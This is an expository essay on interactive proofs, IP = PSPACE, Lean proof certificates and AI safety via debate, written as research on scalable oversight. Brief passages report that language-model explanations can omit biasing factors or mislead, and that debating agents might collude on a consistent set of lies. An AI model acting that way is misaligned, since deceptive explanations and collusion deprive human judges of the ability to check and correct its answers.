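# Debate, interactive proofs and value questions: when an explanation can certify that an answer is right

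## What it takes for an explanation to certify a claim

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power tests the claims of a far more powerful prover. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1980s. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related way to train AI systems, in which two of them argue against each other before a human judge. People already train AI systems partly by rating their answers, but ratings are little use once the rater can no longer see what is wrong with an answer. The theorems about interactive proofs offer some hope, because in them a weak judge reaches correct verdicts on questions it could never answer alone. It is much less clear how far they apply to human judges, or to questions about what is good or right, where nobody can look up the correct answer.

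The theorems build on a distinction between explanations that persuade and explanations that certify. Defining this distinction exactly requires a little complexity theory, the part of computer science that measures how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

### P, NP and PSPACE

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each input. "Is N composite?" is a decision problem (a composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers), and "Is 8051 composite?" is one question in the family. A program could answer any single question by printing a stored answer, so theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the work grows as the inputs get longer. They usually treat a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length.

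P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a × b = c for three given numbers. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the length only quadruples the work. By contrast, finding a factor of a 200-digit number by trial division may require testing divisors up to its square root, which is about 10¹⁰⁰.

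NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes-answer has a witness, a short piece of extra information that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether N has a factor larger than 1 and smaller than k, any factor in that range is a witness, and one division checks it. No one has shown a comparably fast way to find such a factor. The encryption system RSA depends on that difficulty, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains. The article covers rumours that an AI laboratory had found a far faster method, but no evidence of one had appeared by 30 November.

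Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier who can solve the problem can ignore the witness. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it. Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that researchers had regarded this analogue since the 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

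PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. To decide whether at least k primes have n binary digits or fewer, a program can run through all 2ⁿ candidates, test each one and keep a tally. The tally takes about n bits and the program reuses its scratch space for every candidate, so it needs little memory even though its running time grows exponentially with n. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can likewise try all possible witnesses in turn, erasing each before starting the next.

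A prime count has no obvious short witness. A list of the primes with up to 200 binary digits would have roughly 10⁵⁸ entries. Debate is more promising than a written explanation for problems like this.

### Completeness and soundness

A verifier is a procedure V that takes a claim x and an explanation w, and either accepts or rejects. V is complete if every true claim has at least one explanation that V accepts. V is sound if no false claim has any explanation that V accepts. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. NP is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time verifier with both properties, for explanations of polynomial length.

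An accepted explanation certifies its claim if the verifier is sound, meaning that it would accept no explanation of a false claim. If a sound verifier V accepts w as an explanation of x, then x is true. This holds even if the prover is dishonest, and however much cleverer the prover is than the verifier. But soundness depends on every explanation that V could be offered, so a reader who wants to tell whether w certifies x has to know what else V would have accepted, as well as what w says.

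Take the claim that 8051 is composite, with the explanation 83 × 97. The verifier checks that both factors are whole numbers larger than 1 and then multiplies: 83 × 100 is 8300, and taking away 83 × 3 = 249 leaves 8051. For a prime number no pair of factors would pass, so the accepted pair settles the matter. Someone who looked for it by trial division would have failed with 22 primes, from 2 to 79, before reaching 83. Someone quicker might have noticed that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The verifier need not know which route the prover took. (A computer can in fact test whether a number is prime in polynomial time with no help at all. The certificate serves a verifier who can multiply and do little else.)

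Suppose a prover instead argues that 8051 is composite because only about one in nine whole numbers near 8000 is prime, nothing suggests that 8051 is one of them, and a powerful computer reports that it found a factor. The conclusion is true, and a reader would be right to bet on it. But a prover could repeat the argument word for word for 8053, which is prime. The report of a factor would then be a lie, and the verifier would have no way to tell. A verifier who accepts the argument for 8051 would also accept it for 8053, so it certifies neither claim.

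The verifier learns less from rejecting an explanation than from accepting one, because an explanation can fail even when the claim is true. If the prover had offered 7 × 1151 as a factorization of 8051, the verifier would have multiplied, got 8057 and rejected it, but 8051 would still be composite.

Language models are good at producing explanations, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point to evidence that a model's account of its own reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer, and that explanations optimized for plausibility may mislead users. They therefore set aside how the model reached its answer and ask whether a person can check the content of the explanation. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule meets all J requirements about speakers and rooms. The organizer picks one requirement at random and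 checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. With fifty requirements that is only 2 percent, which is poor protection, but the guarantee holds for any model, whatever it replies, and further checks strengthen it. Soundness in this looser sense allows a small chance of error. The paper's framework covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

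### Human judgment as an oracle

Multiplication is a check that anyone can do by following a written rule. Many checks that matter for AI systems have no such rule, such as whether a summary is fair to its author or whether an answer is helpful. Complexity theory can represent such steps with an oracle, a black box that answers questions and whose inner workings no party can use. An algorithm with access to an oracle can ask it a question at any point and get the answer in a single step.

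Theorists model human judgment as an oracle because nobody can write it down as a program, so a theorem that relied on the judge's source code would not apply to people. In the formal analyses of debate, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, human judgments also define what counts as correct, and the protocols are designed to let a verifier catch a wrong claim using only a few of those judgments.

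### Proof checkers as ideal judges

A proof checker is the kind of judge least like an oracle, because all its rules for accepting or rejecting a proof are public. Lean is the proof checker best known among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking; the reference version has about 8,000 lines. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) compares this arrangement to certificates in cryptography, where a small trusted checker tests the results of an untrusted search. A person, a language model or many models can do the search, however unreliable they are, because only the kernel decides whether a proof is accepted. Completeness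 is weaker than in the case of 8051, because a true claim passes only if it has a proof in Lean's logic and somebody finds it.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how far a specialist may rely on such a verdict. The conjecture concerns polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cube. A cube has 6 faces, and a walk along its edges from any corner to any other takes at most 3 steps. The conjecture held that for a polytope with n faces in d dimensions, the longest such walk never exceeds some polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it either way. Most researchers in the field would not have bet on either answer, according to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof made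 by AI. Nobody will verify it by inspecting a counterexample, because the smallest polytope in the construction has a dimension of 10 to the power 10¹⁹, according to what an AI system told Huiberts. Huiberts, a specialist in this area, believed the result without having looked at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That seems a fair description of anyone who has seen that a certificate exists but has not run it. But this authority is unusual because any doubter can repeat the check, though doing so sometimes takes powerful hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million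 lines long. The attempt ran out of memory, and the check required a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

A more serious worry is that the checker itself may be unsound, as Lean's was in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. It was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator recounts in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows. While the bug was open, every false claim therefore had an explanation that Lean would accept, which is the failure that soundness rules out. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the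 report.

The bogus disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, through an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the episode to question the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura replied that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that an AI-assisted search had just found. By October Lean shipped with a kernel that has a proof of its own consistency (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so there is some circularity. The compiler could also still have bugs. Still, a false theorem would now have to get past several checkers that differ in their code and partly in their programming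 language.

### What is left for people to judge

A Lean certificate covers the theorem but not the prose that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. The paper's deliberately wrong proof factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, a version of GPT-6 returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled would not know that the written proof was wrong.

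A kernel also cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant to state, a problem Freer and Subramanian call specification risk. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Soundness protects the reader here, since the kernel would accept no proof of the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel then accepts the proof and certifies a different claim from the one intended. Freer and Subramanian give a milder case from Lean's own library. Its derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, so a familiar formula for derivatives holds without conditions, even at points where it is meaningless.

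Mismatches are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). A sign error has since invalidated three papers, none of which had Lean code. But by Xena's count, in about 38 of the 290 papers that did have Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In those cases, a reader who assumed that the Lean code certified the main result would have been mistaken about what the kernel had accepted.

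Some formal statements are much harder to read than others. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a new bound on the time needed to factor a number. Its formal statement is 13 lines long, and its proof is about 35,000. A reader who knows Lean can check the statement in an afternoon and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to read. The company Axiom announced that it had formalized this theorem, but to be sure what it states, a reader would have to go through around 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded.

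## 1981 to 1992: how a weak verifier came to check a strong prover

The factors of 8051 and a Lean proof are both fixed texts that a verifier can check alone. Some claims, such as a prime count, have no short text that a verifier can check this way. Between 1981 and 1992, computer scientists found that a verifier can do far better on these claims by exchanging messages, either with two strong players who oppose each other or with one prover who cannot predict the next question.

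### Long computations as short games

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) introduced an imaginary computer that can continue in several ways at some steps. Each such step is either existential or universal. An existential step leads to acceptance if at least one of its continuations does, and a universal step only if all of them do. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) explains this as a game in which player 1 picks the continuation at existential steps, player 2 picks it at universal steps, and player 1 wins if the run ends in acceptance. The computer accepts an input if player 1 has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever player 2 does.

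The order of moves can change whether a statement is true. Suppose player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, each either 0 or 1. "For every y there is an x different from y" is true, because player 1 moves second and can pick the opposite of y. "There is an x different from every y" is false, because player 2 moves second and can copy x.

Chandra and colleagues proved that games of polynomial length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Suppose player 1 claims that a program with a small memory will answer yes after 2³⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could run it for that long, so player 1 writes down what the memory will contain at the halfway point. Player 2 picks one of the two halves to dispute, player 1 writes down the memory contents halfway through that half, and so on. After 300 rounds they are disputing a single step of the program, which a judge can check directly. If the original claim is true,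 player 1 can give the real midpoints, and every half will be true. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint player 1 gives, and player 2 can keep choosing a false half until a single step is visibly wrong. With a reasonably fast test for primes, the program that counts the primes of up to 200 binary digits would finish within 2³⁰⁰ steps, so 300 rounds would be enough to settle a dispute over its count.

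Deciding who wins a game of this length is a problem in PSPACE, because a program can explore the possible plays one at a time and needs to remember only the current position and the moves that led to it.

The standard version of the game uses a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. The players take turns setting its variables to true or false, and player 1 wins if the formula comes out true. For "there is an x such that for every y, x OR y", player 1 sets x to true and wins. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any question in PSPACE can be translated into a game of this form.

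The judge of such a game does almost no work. But the verdict is reliable only if player 2 finds a false half every time, and that may take as much computing power as solving the original problem.

### Random questions in place of an opponent

In an interactive proof, the prover faces a polynomial-time verifier, which can flip coins and ask questions, instead of a clever opponent. According to Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed one version in the mid-1980s, and Babai himself independently proposed another. In both, a prover can convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is true, and no prover can do so with probability above 1/3 if it is false. The exact numbers matter little, since the verifier can make the chance of error exponentially small by repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict.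 IP is the class of decision problems that have such a proof.

Graph non-isomorphism was an early example of what random questions add. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. That relabelling is a short witness that the graphs are isomorphic, but there is no obvious short witness that two graphs are not. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof for non-isomorphism, which the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22* dates to 1987. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell, and its answers convince the verifier without revealing how the graphs differ. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks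 exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the graphs differ survives 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

This protocol works only if the verifier keeps its coin flip secret, because a prover who saw the result could always answer correctly. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, the prover sees every coin flip. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that the two versions have the same power.

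### Proving that there is no solution

Babai uses a fable about King Arthur and Merlin to explain why theorists expected little more from interactive proofs. Arthur asks Merlin to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees that this is impossible, but Arthur has no time to check every pairing. Merlin proves it by finding 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies, which Arthur can check. Arthur then asks for the knights to be seated at the Round Table so that no neighbours fight. This is also impossible, but Merlin finds no short way to show it.

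The seating problem is in NP, because a good seating plan is a witness for a yes-answer. No-answers are harder to prove. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues report in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) that theorists generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than NP, and in particular could not prove no-answers to problems as hard as this one.

That belief collapsed within a month. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by e-mail an interactive proof, with several provers, for the permanent. The permanent of a table of 0s and 1s is the number of ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice, so it can count the possible marriages in Arthur's first problem. Problems like the seating plan also reduce to computing a permanent. On 13 December Lund and colleagues announced a protocol that needed only one prover. Babai guesses that at least a dozen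 people then raced to extend it to all of PSPACE. Adi Shamir was the first to succeed, and announced his result on 26 December in an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". In the fable, Merlin reads the e-mail of 13 December in the cave and writes to Arthur at once, offering to prove, with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of error, that the permanent of a table with 103,680,300 rows is zero, which means that no seating plan exists.

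### The sum-check protocol

The protocol for the permanent has a simpler relative, now called sum-check, in which the prover states how many ways there are to make a formula true. The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x AND y becomes xy. Since x OR y is false only when x and y are both false, it becomes f(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three inputs, so its sum over all four is 3. A verifier could add up four values, but a formula with 100 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

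The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic in the field of 97 elements, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. Because 97 is prime, the usual rules of algebra still hold, so two different straight lines agree in at most one point.

An honest prover claims that the sum is 3. The verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open, which is the polynomial f(X, 0) + f(X, 1). The first term is X and the second is 1, so the prover sends X + 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to the claimed 3. The verifier then draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and substitutes it for X. The claim is now that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 11, which has one fewer variable than the original claim.

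In the second round the prover sends f(10, Y) = 10 − 9Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11 as they should. The verifier draws another random number, say 5, and substitutes it for Y to get 10 − 45 = −35, which is 62 in this field. No variables remain, so the verifier can work out f(10, 5) = 1 − (−9)(−4) = −35 from the formula. The two values agree, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 4. If the prover sent the true polynomial, X + 1, the verifier would reject the claim at once, because the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. So the prover has to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2X + 1.

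| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 |
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Its value at the random number 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Second polynomial | 10 − 9Y | 10 + Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 11 = 21 |
| Its value at the random number 5 | 62 | 15 |
| The verifier's own value of f(10, 5) | 62 | 62 |
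| Verdict | accept | reject |

The lines 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree only at X = 0. If the verifier happens to draw 0 in the first round, the prover's false claim turns into a true one, and honest answers from then on will pass. That has a probability of 1/97. After any other draw the prover is left with another false claim and has to send a second false line, which again agrees with the true one in at most one of 97 places. The chance of escape over both rounds is therefore at most 2/97, or about 2 percent. (This prover's exact chance is 1/97 + 96/97 × 1/97 = 193/9409, a hair below the bound.)

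Two rules keep the prover from doing better. The prover must send each polynomial before the verifier draws the number, since a prover who knew the number would be 10 could choose a false line with the correct value at 10. The verifier must reject anything but a straight line, because a curve of high enough degree could agree with X + 1 at 96 of the 97 points and still give a false total.

For longer formulas, Babai bounds the chance that a false claim passes by the number of variables times the length of the formula, divided by the number of values the verifier draws from. A formula of length 1,000 with 100 variables needs a prime above 2¹⁰⁰ to represent every possible count. With a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier asks 100 questions instead of adding up 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, and a false claim passes with probability below 10⁻²⁵. If the verifier accepts a claim that the count is zero, that is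 overwhelming evidence that the formula has no solution.

### From counting to PSPACE

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended the method from counting solutions to games in which two players take turns setting the variables, and so to every problem in PSPACE. Shamir replaced "there is an x" with a sum over x = 0 and x = 1, and "for every y" with a product over y = 0 and y = 1. The result is zero exactly when player 1 loses. In "there is an x such that for every y, x OR y", the formula x OR y equals x when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1, so the product over y is x × 1 = x. Summing over x gives 0 + 1 = 1, so player 1 wins. If player 2 sets both variables, the result is 0 × 1 = 0, and player 1 loses.

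However, each product can double the degree of the polynomial. After 40 products the degree could exceed a trillion, and no prover could send the polynomial to a verifier with limited time. As Babai explains, Shamir avoided this by renaming variables so that none passes through more than two of the products. This keeps every degree roughly proportional to the length of the original formula. The final value can still be enormous, so the prover begins by naming a prime of manageable size that does not divide it, and both sides work with remainders as before.

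The converse, that IP contains nothing outside PSPACE, is easier to prove. The idea, given in *Lecture Notes 22*, is that a program with polynomial memory can compute the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, point out how surprising the full result is compared with alternation, since an opponent who has only polynomial time and random coins is as useful as one who always finds the best move.

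But the prover needs a lot of computing power even to defend a true claim. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, an honest prover showing that a formula has no solution must answer questions about how many solutions there are, which appears to be much harder than telling whether there are any. Lund and colleagues left open whether a prover who can only tell whether formulas have solutions would be enough.

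To check one permanent, the verifier asks the prover only about other permanents. A program that supposedly computes permanents can therefore act as the prover for its own answers. Lund and colleagues show that the verifier can then conclude, with high confidence, either that the answer is correct or that the program goes wrong on some input, without needing to read the program's code.

### Values that are neither true nor false

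In the worked example, the verifier finished by computing f(10, 5). In logic, x can only be true or false, so setting it to 10 makes sense only because f is also a polynomial. The verifier can write that polynomial down from the formula.

The protocol would not work if the verifier drew its random values only from 0 and 1. A dishonest prover can always send a polynomial that is correct at one of these values and wrong at the other, as 2X + 1 is correct at 0 and wrong at 1. The verifier would then lose track of the error half the time in each round, and with 100 variables might catch the lie with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With a large field, the verifier is very likely to catch the lie, because a false polynomial of low degree is wrong at almost every point.

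The proof therefore requires the whole computation to be written as a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at points other than 0 and 1. Fortnow argues in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that this use of algebra is why IP = PSPACE can fail once the computation includes calls to an oracle. An oracle defined on true and false inputs need not have a sensible value for an input of 10.

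### Two provers who disagree

Other researchers kept the second strong player and asked what a verifier could gain from the disagreement. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with a model in which one prover argues that the answer is yes, the other argues that it is no, and the verifier exchanges private messages with each. The verifier does not know which prover is right, but can assume that the one who is right follows the protocol.

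In a 1997 paper, Feige and Kilian determined how much this adds. If the verifier questions both provers in a single round, the games capture exactly PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, they capture EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. The private messages matter because each prover has to answer without seeing what the other has said. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) recall in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* that polynomial-length games in which both players see every move correspond to PSPACE. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the proof that Feige and Kilian's games reach EXP uses the same conversion of formulas into polynomials as the proof of IP = PSPACE.

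Kol and Raz suggest that a customer could give the same computation to two cloud companies and question them if their answers differ. The customer would identify the correct answer with high probability as long as at least one company is reliable, even without knowing which one.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagined a public debate and a voter too busy to catch more than a few random sound bites. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the voter can tell who won from a fixed number of bits, however long the debate was. If the answer is yes and the debater defending it plays correctly, the voter always gets it right. If the answer is no and the other debater plays correctly, the voter is wrong at most half the time, and sampling the debate again reduces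 the error.

A voter who hears so little could easily miss cheating. A debater might misquote the opponent, contradict an earlier statement, or stall so that the debate never reaches a decisive point. In Condon and colleagues' format, the debaters play the game of setting variables, but in each round the speaker restates every line of play on which the opponent has challenged them, along with their reply to each. An honest debater's record of these can only grow, so the last record must contain every earlier one in full.

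The voter starts with the last record from each side. If the two records share a complete line of play, with every variable set, the voter checks whether the formula is true on that line. If they do not, somebody has stalled. The voter then picks an earlier round at random and compares it and the round before it with the final records to see which debater failed to advance the game. A staller can avoid blame in only a few rounds, because each advance brings the game closer to its end. With n variables and g rounds, the voter's chance of wrongly siding with a staller is at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3), which is about 10 percent for 100 variables and 2,000 rounds.

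Up to this point the voter reads whole rounds, and every variable is either true or false. To reduce what the voter reads from a few rounds to a few bits, Condon and colleagues have the debaters encode their messages using low-degree polynomials. A small change to a message then alters a large share of the encoded text, so a random sample is likely to include some of the altered part. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, later made the debates much shorter, with a total length close to the size of the circuit that would judge an ordinary debate on the same question.

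Condon and colleagues wanted the theorem mainly for what it implies about approximation. In a game where players set the variables of a formula made of many clauses, finding the exact number of clauses player 1 can guarantee to make true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. They proved that even estimating this number to within some fixed margin of error is just as hard.

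## 2018: debate with a polynomial-time judge reaches PSPACE

Condon and colleagues imagined two debaters and a busy voter to prove theorems about approximation. In 2018 Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed holding real debates of this kind between two AI systems, with a human judge, to train the systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea, that powerful players can convince a polynomial-time verifier, back to the 1981 work on alternation.

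### The rules of the game

Debate is a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see the same question, and each states an answer, which may match the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whichever agent "said the most useful true thing".

Both agents can be copies of a single model that trains by playing against itself, the way the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate. Since people have limited time, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the training debates in their place.

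In the paper's example, someone asks two agents where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements, and would have changed sides each time. The debate therefore continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. An agent also loses if it switches answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

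The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent that wants to win should tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also admit that training an AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. Rewarding both agents when both seem honest might not remove the danger, because the agents could then agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

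### Adding rounds

To see what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time. H reads the question q and the agents' statements, and outputs yes or no. Of the two agents, Alice tries to get a yes and Bob tries to get a no.

If the agents make no statements, H answers q alone and can solve only problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, H can check it as a witness, which extends the solvable problems to NP.

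A second statement lets Bob reply. Suppose the question is whether some circuit of at most 50 logic gates computes the same function as a given 80-gate circuit. Alice presents a smaller circuit, Bob looks for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, and H only has to run both circuits on that input. Without Bob, Alice could not easily prove her claim, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input wires.

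Bob's objection may have a flaw, which Alice can point out in a third statement, and so on. Each extra statement moves the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. Irving and colleagues match each level to a method of training AI. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

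| Statements | What the debate decides | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning: the model imitates answers that people can give |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning: people judge answers that they could not have given |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | The same, with n growing with the question | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

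Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, notes that P = PSPACE is unlikely because it would imply P = NP, but that researchers are far from ruling it out. If P did equal PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could answer all these questions without the debaters.

### The theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any problem L in PSPACE, there are a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial number of statements for which debate between optimal players always gives the correct answer.

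The proof is short because every question in PSPACE translates into a quantified formula, which describes a game between Alice and Bob. Alice sets the variables marked "there is", and Bob sets those marked "for every". H then substitutes their values and checks in polynomial time whether the formula comes out true. If the quantified formula is true, Alice can always choose values that keep the rest of it true whatever Bob does, so she wins. If it is false, Bob can always keep it false, so he wins.

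Bun gives students the formula ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ (x₁ AND y₁) OR (x₂ AND y₂). It is false, because Bob can set both y₁ and y₂ to false, which makes both ANDs false. But if Alice sets x₁ to true and Bob then sets y₁ to true, the part after the quantifiers is true, and H awards the debate to Alice although her claim is false. H applied its rule correctly, but the verdict is wrong because Bob played badly.

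The translation into a quantified formula uses the halving game from the work on alternation, in which the players dispute a long computation by naming midpoints. Let Rᵢ(A, B) be the claim that a program gets from memory state A to memory state B in at most 2ⁱ steps. This is true if there is a midpoint C for which Rᵢ₋₁(A, C) and Rᵢ₋₁(C, B) are both true. Writing the claim out in this way doubles its length at each halving, so a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps would need a formula with 2³⁰⁰ parts. Bun and Rao (2018), in *Lecture 12*, avoid this by using "for every" to cover both halves with one copy:

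Rᵢ(A, B) = ∃C ∀X ∀Y: if (X, Y) is (A, C) or (C, B), then Rᵢ₋₁(X, Y).

Each halving now adds text roughly in proportion to the size of the program's memory, so the whole formula has polynomial length. In the debate, Alice chooses the midpoint C, and Bob chooses X and Y to say which half he disputes. If Bob names a pair of states that is neither half, the "if" condition fails, so the statement counts as true and he loses. The halving ends at R₀(X, Y), the claim that Y is either the same as X or the next state after it, which H can check directly.

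Like the games of 1981, debates of polynomial length cannot go beyond PSPACE. Irving and colleagues summarize the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes by debate

Some problems allow a more natural debate than one about a program's memory. Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob then picks a half to dispute.

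| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 0–7: 4 (correct) | 8–15: 3 (really 2) | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 8–11: 1 (correct) | 12–15: 2 (really 1) | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 12–13: 1 (correct) | 14–15: 1 (really 0) | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14: 0 (correct) | 15: 1 (really 0) | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and awards the debate to Bob.

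In each round the judge also checks that Alice's two counts add up to her previous one. The true counts for the first two halves are 4 and 2, which add up to 6, so to defend a total of 7 she has to lie about at least one of them, though she can choose which. If she had claimed 6 at the start, she could have given true counts throughout, and any number Bob led the judge to would have matched her claim.

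For primes with up to 200 binary digits, 200 halvings reduce the range to a single number. The judge does 200 additions and one primality test, which is feasible even though there are about 10⁵⁸ such primes.

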